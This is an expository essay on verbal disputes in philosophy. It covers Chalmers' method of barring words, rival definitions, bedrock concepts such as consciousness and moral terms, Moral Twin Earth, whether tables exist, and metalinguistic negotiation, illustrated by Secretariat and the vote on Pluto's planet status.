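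Chalmers asks what this disagreement could be about. Clara and Dan might want to know which ability English speakers call "freedom", which is a question for linguists, or which one people have in mind when they think about freedom, which is a question for psychologists. Once they have both answers, he doesn't see what else there is to find out about freedom. The answers might be evidence about what is valuable. If people value what they call "freedom", and the word refers to freedom₁, that is some reason to think freedom₁ is valuable. But Clara and Dan already agree about how valuable it is.

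They could reply that "Is freedom the same thing as freedom₁?" doesn't mention any words, and that it has a right answer if "freedom" has a definite meaning in their community. Chalmers accepts that there may be a right answer but denies that it matters in itself. Suppose a large prize pays out only if the man went round the squirrel. The campers can still find the answer by settling how to use the phrase "went round". By contrast, suppose people disagree about the exact position of a particle. That disagreement would normally be pointless too, but if the path of an asteroid heading for Earth depended on the particle's position, studying English wouldn't tell anyone whether the asteroid would hit.

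Someone might value the answer about freedom for its own sake, as people value knowing any truth. Chalmers calls this attitude "fetishistic", though he admits he can't settle whether such values are objective. His reply here depends on readers sharing his sense of what is worth knowing. Sharing it is easy for the squirrel and fairly easy for physicalism, but much harder for words like "right" and "conscious", for which he makes an exception.

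### Rival definitions of a verbal dispute

Chalmers defines a verbal dispute as one that arises from a disagreement about meaning. Other philosophers have proposed different definitions, often because it is hard in some cases to say who means what.

*Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* (Cohnitz, 2020) discusses two such cases from Brendan Balcerak Jackson. In English, a billion is 10^9, but the German word "Billion" means 10^12. Fozzy, an American, says that more than seven billion people live on Earth. Guido, a native German speaker, answers in English that there are far fewer. Guido intends to use "billion" in its ordinary English meaning, so he contradicts Fozzy and says something false. Yet they don't disagree about how many people there are.

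In the other case, which Balcerak Jackson adapted from Alan Sidelle, Rolf and Scooter have just seen a film with Burt Lancaster and Kirk Douglas. Rolf mixes up the two stars and says that Kirk Douglas was menacing, while picturing Lancaster. Scooter, who knows which actor is which, replies that Douglas wasn't menacing but Lancaster was. Since the name "Kirk Douglas" refers to Douglas no matter whom Rolf is picturing, he and Scooter have also contradicted each other.

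If a verbal dispute requires the two parties to express different propositions, neither dispute is verbal. Chalmers' definition does better, because Guido has a false belief about an English word and Rolf has one about a name. But Cohnitz has two objections to explaining the disputes by beliefs about meaning. First, young children use words long before they can think about what words mean, so they may have no such beliefs. Second, if the community determines what Guido's words mean, it may also determine what he believes. He would then believe, as Fozzy does, that "billion" means a billion, and it would be hard to say which belief about the word they disagree on.

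These problems affect the definition but not the test, which people can use without a theory of what determines a word's meaning. If Fozzy and Guido bar "billion" and write out the numbers, they will agree that there are more than 7,000,000,000 people on Earth and fewer than 7,000,000,000,000. If Rolf and Scooter bar the actors' names and point at the screen, they will agree about which man was menacing.

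Jenkins (2013), in *Merely Verbal Disputes*, defines a merely verbal dispute without mentioning beliefs about meaning. The parties must be sincere, they must not disagree about the subject matter, and they must seem to disagree only because they use some part of the language differently. The sincerity requirement excludes people who play devil's advocate. Suppose a lawyer practises a case by arguing against a colleague she secretly agrees with. On Chalmers' rougher gloss, a dispute over a sentence is verbal if the parties would agree about the sentence once they agreed about its words. The lawyer and her colleague already agree about both, so the gloss wrongly counts their argument as verbal. Chalmers' test gives the same wrong result, because there is no sentence on which they really disagree. Applying the test only to people who mean what they say avoids the problem.

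Cohnitz thinks that sincerity isn't enough. On one reading of the history, Carnap and Quine agreed that we find out what exists by looking at what exists according to the best scientific theories. Carnap thought it was a bad idea to call this "ontology", but Quine saw no harm in it. If they both knew this, they only appeared to disagree, and only to later readers. Cohnitz therefore requires the parties to believe that they disagree. On his account, a dispute is merely verbal if rational speakers would lose that belief once they distinguished the different ways they apply their words, using concepts available to all of them.

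Balcerak Jackson traces verbal disputes to a failure in the conversation, in which the parties are not trying to answer the same question. For example, a stranger asks Kermit and Gonzo where to buy books on metaphysics. In American English the word can mean a branch of philosophy or the study of things like past lives. Gonzo assumes the stranger is interested in past lives and recommends a bookshop. Kermit assumes she wants philosophy and says the shop has no books on metaphysics. They may have exactly the same beliefs about what the word can mean and differ only about what the stranger meant. Koch's example of two philosophers who falsely agree about free will has much the same structure. Barring "metaphysics" resolves Kermit and Gonzo's dispute too, since they agree about which books the shop sells.

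Vermeulen (2018), in *Verbal Disputes and the Varieties of Verbalness*, bases her account of verbal disputes on what speakers intend to convey. The parties use the same sentence to convey different things that don't conflict, and each thinks the other is denying what they themselves meant. In one of her examples, Muriel says "I've seen a thief with our telescope", meaning that she looked through it. John thinks she means the thief was carrying it, and tells her the telescope is still upstairs.

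This example is a problem for both the test and Chalmers' definition. Muriel and John may agree on what every word means, but the sentence has two meanings because its grammar allows "with our telescope" to go with either the seeing or the thief. If they barred "telescope" and said "the instrument upstairs", they would have the same misunderstanding. They need to rephrase the whole sentence, so it seems better to treat the contested word as one of several possible sources of a verbal dispute.

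### Disputes about what it is to be a fish

Sassarini (2025), in *Frege Puzzles in Metaphysical Debates*, questions whether the standard examples of verbal disputes are verbal. Suppose a fisherman and a biologist repeat the dispute between Ishmael and Linnaeus, agreeing about what whales are like but not about whether they are fish. The usual diagnosis is that they mean different things by "fish". Sassarini suggests that they may instead disagree about what it is to be a fish. That is a question about animals, and two people could disagree about it without knowing the English word.

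The two diagnoses call for different work. A dictionary might settle what "fish" means, but people who want to know what a fish is must ask which features matter most in classifying animals. Sassarini compares this with asking whether polar bears and brown bears are one species. Their ancestors may have separated about 500,000 years ago, but the two can still produce fertile offspring. The answer depends on whether shared ancestry or interbreeding matters more, and biologists may have good theoretical reasons to prefer one criterion.

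People who disagree about what a fish is will usually disagree about the word too. Sassarini admits she is unsure whether she has her belief about fish because of a belief about "fish", or the reverse. Chalmers left this difficulty with "because" open, and it is a serious problem for his definition.

A defender of the test could reply that the dispute must be empty whatever its cause, because the fisherman and the biologist agree about everything once they stop using "fish". Sassarini answers with a puzzle that the logician Gottlob Frege described in 1892. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are both names for the planet Venus. Jane believes that Hesperus is bright but has never heard that Hesperus is Phosphorus. The puzzle is whether she already believes that Phosphorus is bright.

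The same question arises about whales. Suppose that being a fish simply is being an aquatic vertebrate. The biologist agrees that whales are aquatic vertebrates. Has he thereby agreed that they are fish? Philosophers have three main kinds of answer:

- The two sentences express different propositions, because they present the same facts in different ways. He can therefore accept one and reject the other.
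- The two sentences express the same proposition, but whether it is correct to say that someone believes it can depend on how they think of it. He still hasn't agreed that whales are fish.
- The two sentences express the same proposition, and anyone who believes it in one form believes it. He has therefore agreed that whales are fish, even while he denies it.

Only the third answer implies that the two men agree completely, and Sassarini argues that it would also make real disputes count as empty. In his example, Jack and Jill see someone in the distance. Jack says it is their friend John, and Jill says it isn't. If it is John, the third answer implies that they already agree it is, because both believe that John is John, yet nobody would call their dispute empty for that reason.

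This is a good reply to the claim that complete agreement always makes a dispute empty, but the comparison with John is less helpful than it looks. Jack and Jill still disagree after barring the name, because Jack expects the man to recognise them when he comes closer and Jill does not. The fisherman and the biologist expect the same things of every whale, though they might still disagree about which way of grouping animals explains more.

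The point at issue is whether that disagreement was part of the original one. Chalmers would presumably say that it bears on whether whales are fish only through how people should use "fish", and he excludes disagreements of that kind. Sassarini would say that it bears directly on what fish are. The exclusion determines whether this dispute counts as verbal, though it seemed harmless when it ruled out an argument about who was president of the astronomical society. The two men arguing about whales can discuss which grouping explains more without deciding whether that was their original question. If neither grouping is better, Sassarini allows that their dispute may be verbal in a sense.

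In a revised version of his paper, Chalmers responds playfully to opponents who deny that disputes of this kind are verbal. He says one could call them "schmerbal disputes" instead, since nothing substantive depends on the word "verbal". This applies the subscript gambit to his own subject. It works against people who object only to the label, but it doesn't answer Sassarini's objection that some of these disputes are worth having.

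### When the test may give the wrong result

The test requires people to tell whether a remaining disagreement is verbal. Kocurek argues in *Modeling Metadisputes* that sometimes there may be no fact about whether it is. Suppose one philosopher says that chairs exist, and another says that only particles exist, some of them arranged in the shape of a chair. We could say that they mean the same thing by "exist" but have different beliefs about the world, or that they have the same beliefs about the world but use "exist" differently. Both descriptions fit every sentence that either philosopher accepts, and Kocurek doubts that any objective fact settles which is right. Kocurek has also argued that no test for verbal disputes works in every case.

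The worry is more convincing for "exist" than for most words. If someone described Guido as having strange beliefs about the world's population, he could show that the description was wrong by writing the number down. With "exist", it is hard to think of a similar test for the two philosophers.

Cohnitz describes how the test might mistake a conceptual difference for a real disagreement. In an example he takes from Chalmers, a human and a Martian look at two apples on a bare table. The human counts two objects and the Martian counts three, because Martians also regard the pair of apples as an object. Chalmers suggests that they could settle the matter by saying there are two h-objects and three m-objects. But suppose the human still insists that the third m-object doesn't really exist, and the Martian insists that it does. They may have different basic concepts of existence, which neither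 can define in simpler terms or explain to the other.

The two sides' disagreement survives the new labels, and they can't restate it in other words, so under Chalmers' test it may pass for a substantive dispute about the most basic concepts. Cohnitz thinks they are still talking past each other, but can't discover this by drawing distinctions because neither has the other's concept. He calls this a deep conceptual disagreement, and complains that the test is too lenient on philosophers, since the words they argue about are so often their most basic ones.

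## Real disputes that cannot be stated once the word is barred

Imagine a language with words for people and objects but only one evaluative word, "good". Two of its speakers agree that a man found a wallet in the street and kept it, but disagree about whether that was good. If we apply Chalmers' method of elimination and bar the word, they can still talk about the wallet, the money in it and how long its owner looked for it. They agree about all of these, so they have nothing left to argue about, like James's campers without the word "round".

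The campers had nothing to argue about because they agreed, but these two speakers have only run out of words. They would start arguing again if they learned the English words "fair" and "selfish". Chalmers calls it vocabulary exhaustion when barring a word leaves people without the words to state a real dispute. Barring one evaluative word rarely does this in English, which has many others. But the method also bars synonyms, and people often have to repeat it, so English speakers can run out of words too.

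### Three disputes that end in silence

Suppose a woman promises a dying friend that she will spend his savings on a marble tomb. After his death she secretly gives the money to a children's hospital. A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, says she did the right thing, but a Kantian, who thinks some duties hold whatever the results, says she did not.

They can bar "right" and use two numbered words instead. An act is right₁ if everyone could follow the rule behind it, and right₂ if it produces more happiness than any alternative. They agree that the gift was right₂, but not right₁, because nobody would believe such promises if everyone broke them on finding a better use for the money. They still disagree about whether people ought to do what is right₁ or what is right₂. But "ought" means much the same as "right", and if they bar it too, they will just turn to "duty", "wrong"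 and "should". Once they have given up every moral word, they agree about everything they can still say. Anna and Ben, who disagreed about whether a thief deserved punishment, would reach the same point if they gave up "right" as well as "deserves".

The consequentialist and the Kantian still seem to disagree, because they would give different advice to the next person who made such a promise. Agreeing on definitions would not settle which advice to give.

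Suppose two people agree about how mice behave and how their brains work, but disagree about whether mice are conscious. If they bar "conscious", one can say that mice have experiences, or that there is something it is like to be a mouse, and the other can deny it. These sentences make clear that they aren't arguing about whether mice are awake, but otherwise only restate the question. "Mice can see" doesn't help either, because both people accept it if it means that mice use their eyes to avoid obstacles, and they still disagree if it means that mice have visual experiences. Once they have barred every word for experience, they can't say what they disagree about.

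The last of Chalmers' hard cases concerns ordinary objects. One metaphysician holds that only particles exist, and another holds that tables exist too, but they agree about where all the particles are. If they bar "exist", they can say that only particles exist₁, and that a table exists₂ whenever particles are arranged in the shape of a table. Both accept that tables exist₂ and do not exist₁. They may insist that this leaves open whether tables exist, but they have no way to ask that question once they have also given up "there are" and "real".

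Dowell and Wilson also had nothing left to dispute once they gave up "physicalism", and the natural conclusion in their case was that the dispute was verbal. So the fact that two people can't state their dispute without a word doesn't by itself show whether the dispute was verbal or real. Chalmers points out that philosophers who think moral statements are about somebody's preferences can treat moral disputes between people who agree on all the other facts as verbal too. On that view, the Kantian and the consequentialist may just be talking about different people's preferences.

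### Bedrock disputes and bedrock concepts

Chalmers calls a substantive dispute bedrock if no dispute in more basic terms underlies it. Strictly, a dispute is bedrock with respect to a particular word. The dispute over whether mice are conscious may be bedrock with respect to "conscious", but not with respect to "mice", since people who barred that word could describe the animals instead. A bedrock concept is one so basic that people cannot restate substantive disputes involving it in more basic terms.

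An underlying dispute has to explain what is at issue, not just why people hold their views. One person may think that mice are conscious because they nurse their injuries, and another may deny that mice are conscious because she thinks they don't nurse them. Their disagreement about behaviour led to their disagreement about consciousness, but behaviour isn't what they mean by consciousness. By contrast, two people who argue about free will may really be disagreeing about whether anyone deserves punishment. A dispute can be bedrock even if people can give evidence on both sides. They can investigate whether mice are conscious without being able to put the question in simpler words.

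Few words qualify. If two people agree about a vehicle's wheels, engine and use but disagree about whether it is a car, they are disagreeing about the word. Chalmers suggests these candidates, most of them with a question mark:

- Experience: consciousness, and perhaps particular qualities such as the way red looks.
- Norms: what people ought to do, and what they ought to believe.
- Logic and mathematics: "not" and "there exists".
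- Laws of nature: what must happen, given the laws.
- Space and time: where things are relative to one another, and which event came first.
- The speaker's own position: "I" and "now".
- Possibly explanation, since so many philosophical disputes turn into disputes about what explains what.

A bedrock concept need not stand for anything basic in nature. Someone may believe that consciousness is nothing more than brain activity and still think that no description of brains can replace the concept of consciousness. Electric charge may be a basic property of matter, but the concept of charge is not bedrock, because people can restate a dispute about a particle's charge by describing how the particle affects other things.

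### How to check a claim that a concept is bedrock

Chalmers has no foolproof way to tell which concepts are bedrock. The simplest evidence is that people keep looking for an underlying dispute and don't find one. This evidence is stronger if the concept also keeps appearing in explanations of other concepts. "Ought" is one such concept, since some disputes about whether a belief is justified turn out to be about what people ought to believe. But mathematicians reasoned about limits long before anyone defined them exactly, so repeated failure may only mean that nobody has found the right words yet.

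Philosophers often argue about consciousness from what they can conceive, such as an atom-for-atom duplicate of you that has no experiences. If this description makes sense, then a complete account of the physical facts leaves open whether anyone has experiences, and no dispute about physical facts can underlie the dispute about consciousness. Chalmers notes in *Conceptual Analysis and Ordinary Language Philosophy* that this argument doesn't depend on the word "consciousness". It requires only that people have some property, whatever anyone calls it, that such a duplicate could conceivably lack.

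A critic therefore can't answer the argument just by barring the word, but can deny that anyone has really conceived of the duplicate. The duplicate would say that it had experiences and would describe its toothache just as you would. Someone who thinks that consciousness consists of such abilities will find the description of the duplicate contradictory. People are therefore likely to draw the conclusion they already believed.

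The philosopher G. E. Moore devised a similar check for moral words, known as the open-question argument. If "good" meant "pleasant", asking whether a pleasant thing is good would be like asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. But people can sensibly ask whether the pleasure a bully takes in bullying is good. Moore thought any definition of "good" in non-moral terms would leave a similar question open. One weakness of the argument is that a correct definition may not be obvious. Someone could understand the exact definition of a limit and still sensibly wonder whether it captures what mathematicians had meant.

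### Moral Twin Earth

Another reply to Moore compares goodness to water. Chemists discovered that water is H₂O, which nobody could have learned from the meaning of "water", and goodness may likewise be a natural property that no definition captures. Richard Boyd, who defends a view of this kind, holds that a moral word refers to whatever property causally regulates its use. Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, argue that this theory would reduce real moral disputes to disputes about words.

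Their argument adapts a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers is a different compound, XYZ. People there call it "water", but their word refers to XYZ and ours refers to H₂O. A chemist from Earth who says "water is H₂O" and a local chemist who says "water is not H₂O" are both right.

Suppose a property concerning the results of actions regulates how people on Earth use "right", while a property concerning duties regulates how people on Moral Twin Earth use it. If Boyd's theory is correct, the word has different meanings on the two planets. Someone from Earth who says it was right to give the tomb money to the hospital would then not contradict a visitor from Moral Twin Earth who says it was wrong. Horgan and Timmons find this hard to believe. In a later version with humans and Martians, they argue that the two peoples would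 translate each other's moral words and debate moral questions together.

Horgan and Timmons think people on Earth may already differ this much. Putnam described a disagreement with his colleague Robert Nozick, who thought it wrong for governments to spend money on welfare or even public schools. By Putnam's account, Nozick would have considered mass illiteracy very bad but thought only private charity could legitimately prevent it. Horgan and Timmons doubt that more information or reflection would have led the two men to agree. Boyd's theory would then imply that Putnam and Nozick meant different things by "wrong".

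If Horgan and Timmons are correct, people can share the concept of rightness even if they apply it by completely different standards. Chalmers expects this to be true of bedrock concepts. By contrast, two people who consistently applied "go round" by different standards would probably mean different things by it.

McPherson describes Moral Twin Earth and the open-question argument as the two most influential challenges to realists' accounts of moral language, but neither has ended the debate. Levy argues in *Moore on Twin Earth* that the thought experiment fails. Geirsson (2005) has other objections to Boyd's theory in *Moral Twin-Earth and Semantic Moral Realism* but thinks it survives Moral Twin Earth. Elliott and Isserow argue that even philosophers who analyse moral words in natural terms have no special difficulty with disagreements between communities.

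The thought experiment also relies on our sense that the two peoples would really be disagreeing. If they had to run a hospital together, they would certainly have something to argue about, even if they meant different things by "right". So the case is better evidence that the argument would be worth having than that the two peoples share a concept.

### Do tables exist?

The metaphysical dispute about whether tables exist is easier to dismiss, because it makes no difference to how anyone would run a hospital. *Ontological Realism* (Sider 2009) traces the recent debate to a question Peter van Inwagen asked in 1987: what does one have to do to some objects to make them compose a further object? Some philosophers answer that any objects already do, so the coins in your pocket and the Eiffel Tower together make up a further object. Others answer that nothing would be enough and only particles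 exist, though van Inwagen made an exception for living things.

One might suspect that the two sides mean different things by "table". Sider shows that the trouble lies elsewhere. Suppose the world contained exactly two particles. Someone who thinks that any objects compose a further one would say that there are at least three things, and someone who believes only in particles would deny it. In logical notation, they disagree about this sentence:

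∃x∃y∃z (x ≠ y & x ≠ z & y ≠ z)

The sentence contains only "there is" (∃), "and", "not" and "is the same as", with no word for tables or for anything else in particular. The two sides clearly agree on what the last three mean, so if they mean different things by the sentence, the difference must be in "there is".

Hirsch (2005), in *Physical-Object Ontology, Verbal Disputes, and Common Sense*, argues that the dispute is verbal. His test begins with an acquaintance who insisted that a drinking glass is a kind of cup. Hirsch imagines a whole community that talks as she does. In its language, "cup" would presumably mean any vessel made for drinking, since otherwise we would have to suppose that everyone there keeps making inexplicable mistakes about objects in plain view. Her sentence is therefore true in that community's language, and Hirsch's denial is true in the language of people who talk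 as he does. A dispute is verbal if each side speaks truly in the language of its own imagined community, so that the only question left is which language is English.

Some disputes are not verbal by this test. Another friend believed that a ball thrown into the air hits the ground much faster than it left the hand. A community that said this would take it back after a few experiments, so it is best to interpret its members as mistaken about balls. Hirsch also sees no plausible way to interpret both sides of a dispute about whether there is extraterrestrial life as speaking truly.

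No experiment would persuade a community that denied that tables exist. Its members would say "there is no table here, only particles arranged like one", but they would use those particles as we use a table. Hirsch thinks we should interpret each group, those who deny tables and those who believe in them, as speaking truly in its own language. Since ordinary English speakers say that there are tables, he concludes that tables exist.

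Sider notes that the metaphysicians would reject the translations offered to them, unlike people in an ordinary verbal dispute. Two people arguing about whether geese live by the bank will accept the translations "river bank" and "financial bank". But the metaphysician who believes in tables denies that "there is a table" means only that some particles are arranged like a table, because she thinks the table is one more thing to count. Sider admits that this doesn't refute the view that the dispute is verbal, since people can talk past each other without being able to tell.

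Sider's main reply is that some meanings fit the structure of the world better than others. Suppose "grue" applies to things that are green before a certain date and things that are blue from then on. People could describe colours with "grue" without saying anything false, but they would miss how green things are really alike. He thinks one meaning of "there is" similarly fits the world better than its rivals. If both metaphysicians intend that meaning, they really disagree and one of them is wrong.

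In support, Sider points out that logical words such as "there is" have been indispensable to science and everyday thought for centuries, which is some reason to think they match something in the world. But this doesn't help us choose between the metaphysicians, because both their meanings obey the usual rules of logic and a physicist could make the same predictions with either. Sider thinks philosophers can choose by criteria such as simplicity and fit with science, though he acknowledges worries about whether these are enough. If they aren't, the question could be real even though no one can find the answer.

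Chalmers thinks that Hirsch's method of interpreting people is unreliable for bedrock concepts. Suppose one community says that only humans are conscious and another says that flies are too, though both know all the relevant biology. To avoid accusing either community of a mistake, we would have to say that they mean different things by "conscious". But if they share a basic concept of experience, one of them is wrong about flies. Hirsch's method therefore can't establish that "exist" isn't bedrock, because it is reliable only for words that aren't bedrock.

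### Does the barring have a natural end?

Chalmers considers a holist objection that words form a web in which no concept is a privileged place to start or stop. On this view, people can explain a dispute about whether mice see as one about whether mice are conscious, or the reverse. They can also turn a question about what someone ought to do into one about whether an act is murder, and back again.

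Chalmers replies that a holist can still accept that some families of words are bedrock. People can replace "conscious" with "see" or "feel", but they can't state the dispute about mice without some word for experience. Similarly, "murder" belongs to the moral family along with "ought". He adds that explanations within a family seem to work better in one direction. If people disagree about whether mice see, it helps to tell them that they are really disagreeing about whether mice have experiences, but the reverse doesn't help much. He admits that he has no conclusive argument for this ordering, and that an opponent could attribute it to human psychology.

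Vocabulary exhaustion requires only families of related words. If barring every word for experience makes a real question impossible to ask, it doesn't matter which of those words was the most basic.

### Protecting a confused word or dismissing a real question

If some disputes are bedrock, anyone losing an argument can claim that theirs is. Two people might agree about everything a virus does, including that it can multiply only inside a cell, and still argue about whether it is alive. One of them could say that the question can't be restated because "alive" is bedrock. Chalmers acknowledges that people could defend "physicalism" in the same way. He rejects that defence because nothing important seems to depend on the word once people agree about everything else. But this is a judgment about one word, and people attached to a word may judge differently.

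Barring a word can just as easily dismiss a real question. Suppose a patient lay paralysed during an operation, under an anaesthetic that may have been too weak, and remembers nothing. If witnesses at the hospital's inquiry may talk only about movement, heart rate and memory, nobody can ask whether the operation hurt. The rule would end the discussion without showing that the question was empty.

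The philosopher Daniel Dennett and Chalmers disagreed about which of these mistakes people are likely to make with "conscious". Dennett argued that once we know what a creature can distinguish, what it can report and what it can think about its own thoughts, any further question about whether it is conscious is empty. If he was right, people who keep asking are making the same mistake as the person who insists that "alive" is bedrock. Chalmers thinks there is a further question, and if he is right, barring the word would be the same mistake as the hospital's rule.

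The method of elimination can't decide between Chalmers and Dennett. Suppose they agree about everything a mouse can do. Chalmers would say that they still disagree about whether it has experiences, and Dennett could reply that they disagree only about a word. If they barred every word for experience, they would have no disagreement left to state, as we would expect on either view. To settle the question, they would have to argue about whether the physical duplicate is conceivable and whether a creature's abilities explain everything about it that needs explaining. Chalmers accepts that no such argument has convinced everyone.

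We can at least ask what depends on the answer. A doctor would treat the infection the same way whether or not the virus was alive. But two people who agree about what mice can do may still disagree about whether glue traps are cruel, because only one of them thinks that mice suffer. This is a good reason not to ban the word "conscious" too quickly. Dennett could reply that whether the traps are cruel also depends only on what mice can do, so the example doesn't prove that Chalmers is right.

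## Disputes over what a word should mean

People may keep using the word "conscious" because they have no other way to ask whether mice suffer. They also argue over words they could easily replace, as in the tomato case, where a tax depended on whether tomatoes counted as "vegetables".

Whenever a law, a payment, an honour or blame depends on whether a word applies, people can separate the word's senses perfectly and still have a reason to argue about which sense it should have.

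### Was Secretariat an athlete?

The philosopher Peter Ludlow once heard a heated argument on sports radio about whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century. *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2013) reduces the argument to one speaker saying that Secretariat is an athlete and another saying that he is not.

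Both speakers know how fast Secretariat was and which races he won. But one regularly applies "athlete" to animals as well as people, and the other applies it only to people. Plunkett and Sundell take this as evidence that the speakers mean different things by the word. We could write athlete₁ for any creature that excels at a sport and athlete₂ for a human being who does. Secretariat was an athlete₁ but not an athlete₂, so each speaker has said something true.

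The first speaker also conveys that "athlete" should cover horses, at least when people are drawing up such a list, and the second conveys that it should not. Nobody can follow both recommendations. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, a dispute in which speakers advocate rival views of what a word should mean by the way they use it.

Plunkett and Sundell use a simpler example from the linguist Chris Barker to explain how a sentence about a horse can convey advice about a word. A visitor at a party asks what counts as tall in this country. The host looks towards the physicist Richard Feynman, standing nearby, and says that around here, Feynman is tall. The visitor can already see how tall Feynman is, so learns only how the locals use "tall".

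The host is reporting an existing standard, but Oscar and Callie, who are cooking chili for the party, have none to report. Oscar tastes the chili and says it is spicy. Callie says it isn't spicy at all, though they agree about what it tastes like. Cooks tend to stop adding spice once they have agreed to call a dish spicy, so Callie has a reason to resist the word. If they argued openly about whether to call the chili spicy, they would clearly disagree. Plunkett and Sundell argue that Oscar and Callie disagree just as much when they express the same views by simply using the word.

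A disagreement may be real and still not matter much. In *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation*, Plunkett and Sundell (2023) list many reasons people might have one. The callers on the radio might care about how people treat animals, or might want to reserve a certain kind of praise for human beings. Other people just enjoy arguing about whether a hot dog is a sandwich.

James's squirrel is different because most of the campers lost interest once he had explained the two senses of "going round". Rudolph (2023), in *Contested Metalinguistic Negotiation*, uses this difference to separate merely verbal disputes, which end when the parties learn what each other means, from metalinguistic negotiations, which continue. The radio callers could have gone on arguing even after someone distinguished athlete₁ from athlete₂, because they would still have had to settle whether Secretariat belonged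 on the list.

The difference depends on the situation, not the words. The campers would also have had a reason to keep arguing if they had been competing for a prize, as in Chalmers' version of the story.

### Disagreement without a shared meaning

Plunkett and Sundell also use metalinguistic negotiation to answer the argument from Moral Twin Earth. Horgan and Timmons inferred that people on the two planets mean the same thing by "right", since otherwise they could not really disagree. Plunkett and Sundell reject this inference. In their example, Bob, from Earth, uses "morally right" to mean roughly what produces the most happiness, while Chris, from Moral Twin Earth, uses it to mean what agrees with Kant's moral law. Bob says it is often morally right to lie to make people happy, and Chris says it never is. Both statements are true in the speakers' own senses.

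Yet people on both planets use whatever they call "morally right" to decide how to treat others and whom to hold responsible. Bob and Chris each think that people should use his own concept to make these decisions. They disagreed about this before they met, though neither had heard of the other's language. Once they meet, they also have to argue about which concept the words "morally right" should express.

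Plunkett and Sundell claim only that this account of Bob and Chris is plausible enough to stop us from quickly inferring that people who disagree must mean the same thing by their words. They also admit that the account is hardest to apply to the most basic evaluative words, such as "good" and "ought". We would expect this difficulty if such concepts are bedrock. Bob and Chris can ask which concept they ought to use for "morally right", but if they then dispute the meaning of "ought", they have no obvious word left for asking which concept to use.

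### The vote on Pluto

Most metalinguistic negotiations have no official end, but astronomers voted on what "planet" should mean. Since the 1990s they had been finding icy bodies beyond Neptune with orbits like Pluto's. In 2005 they found Eris, which has more mass than Pluto. If Pluto was a planet, it was hard to see why Eris wasn't, and astronomers were likely to find more such bodies.

The International Astronomical Union debated the definition of "planet" in August 2006. Some proposals would have raised the number of planets to as many as 14 (Cooper, 2026, *It's been 20 years since Pluto lost planet status*). On 24 August the members adopted a three-part definition. Pluto meets the first two conditions but fails the third because it shares its region with many other bodies, so it became a "dwarf planet".

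Nobody at the meeting needed to dispute Pluto's size, shape or orbit. They could also have agreed about which bodies each definition would include:

| Definition of "planet" | Pluto | Eris | The Moon | How many planets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orbits the Sun, is nearly round and has cleared its neighbourhood | no | no | no | 8 |
| Orbits the Sun and is nearly round | yes | yes | no | at least 13 |
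| Is nearly round, whether it orbits the Sun or a planet | yes | yes | yes | more than 100 |
| Is on the list that schools taught before 2006 | yes | no | no | 9 |

The vote decided which of these bodies the Union would call planets, but not which grouping is most useful for every kind of research. Someone studying how bodies affect each other's orbits has reason to care whether a body has cleared its neighbourhood. A geologist may care more that Pluto has mountains, glaciers and a thin atmosphere, as Pearson (2026) notes in *Making Pluto a planet again sounds simple. It isn't*.

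Twenty years later, some scientists still reject the decision. Alan Stern, who led the New Horizons mission to Pluto, opposed it. The planetary astronomer Paul Byrne told Cooper that Pluto, Eris and the other dwarf planets are planets, though he accepts that the debate is partly semantic. In April 2026 the head of NASA, Jared Isaacman, told a Senate committee that he was in the camp of "Make Pluto a Planet Again".

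On the other side, Wong (2026), in *Pluto isn’t a planet for the same reason whales aren’t fish*, argues that a thing's history helps determine its natural category. Mike Brown (2026), in *Mike Brown is very sorry, but Pluto still isn’t a planet*, thinks that any decision to make Pluto a planet again would be driven more by nostalgia than by science. Brown is right about the old list of nine, since no simple physical definition fits only those nine. His charge is less fair to Byrne, who would accept a much longer list.

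Rudolph describes exactly what two such people disagree about. In Robert Stalnaker's standard theory of conversation, people keep track of the ways the world might be, and each statement they accept rules some of these out. If you tell me that Pluto has an atmosphere, I stop considering worlds in which it has none. But two astronomers who know all the relevant facts about Pluto have only one world, w, left to consider, so on this theory they have nothing to disagree about.

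Rudolph therefore replaces each world with a pair, made up of a world and an interpretation that gives each word a meaning. Let i₁ give "planet" the Union's meaning, and let i₂ give it the meaning "orbits the Sun and is nearly round". The astronomers start with two possibilities:

- (w, i₁), in which "Pluto is a planet" is false
- (w, i₂), in which "Pluto is a planet" is true

Accepting the sentence rules out the first pair, and accepting its denial rules out the second. Accepting both would leave no pair, so the two astronomers disagree even though they agree about w. The same sentence can also carry ordinary information. A child who uses "planet" in the Union's sense but has never heard of Neptune learns a fact about the solar system from "Neptune is a planet".

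People can have better or worse reasons for choosing an interpretation. Rudolph considers how most people use the word, whether a use hides or reveals moral harm, how well it fits scientific categories, and whether someone has adopted it in bad faith. These reasons can conflict. Activists who applied the word "rape" to forced sex within marriage went against common usage and the law of the time, but they had a very good moral reason. Someone who calls broccoli a fruit while knowing that it has no seeds is not mistaken about broccoli, but has no comparable reason to use the word that way.

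### "We aren't arguing about words"

Stern and Byrne might well answer that they are talking about Pluto, not English. Many people would say the same about their own disputes, and this is the main objection to the idea. Herman Cappelen argues that Plunkett and Sundell's account makes implausible predictions about what speakers care about and what they think would settle their dispute. A caller to the radio station cares about a horse, and wouldn't look in a dictionary to find out whether it belongs on the list.

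*Metalinguistic Negotiation and Speaker Error* (Plunkett and Sundell 2021) argues that people can be wrong about what their own disputes concern. People speak a language fluently without knowing much about how it works, so a dispute may be about what a word should mean even if the speakers deny it. This argument is reasonable, but someone could use it to defend almost any theory of what people are really arguing about.

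Plunkett and Sundell's other reply, in *Metalinguistic Negotiation and Matters of Language* (2022), is better. It separates the disagreement that a conversation immediately expresses from the speakers' other disagreements. In an example from their 2013 paper, Martha and George argue about whether Subarus are good cars because they have to buy a car together. They care more about what to buy, but they are still arguing about Subarus. Similarly, the callers may be arguing about how to use "athlete" because they disagree about what praise a horse deserves, and they can care far more about the praise than about the word. A dictionary would not help, because it records how people use "athlete" and the callers disagree about how people should use it.

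Rudolph adds that the two sides sometimes disagree about what kind of dispute they are having, so one of them must be mistaken. In 2019 the *New York Times Magazine* published the 1619 Project, a collection of essays that put slavery at the centre of American history. In one essay, Nikole Hannah-Jones wrote that one of the colonists' primary reasons for declaring independence was to protect slavery. A group of historians demanded corrections and said that the errors were "matters of verifiable fact". The project's defenders thought it was a matter of interpretation how many colonists must have a motive before it counts as a motive of "the colonists".

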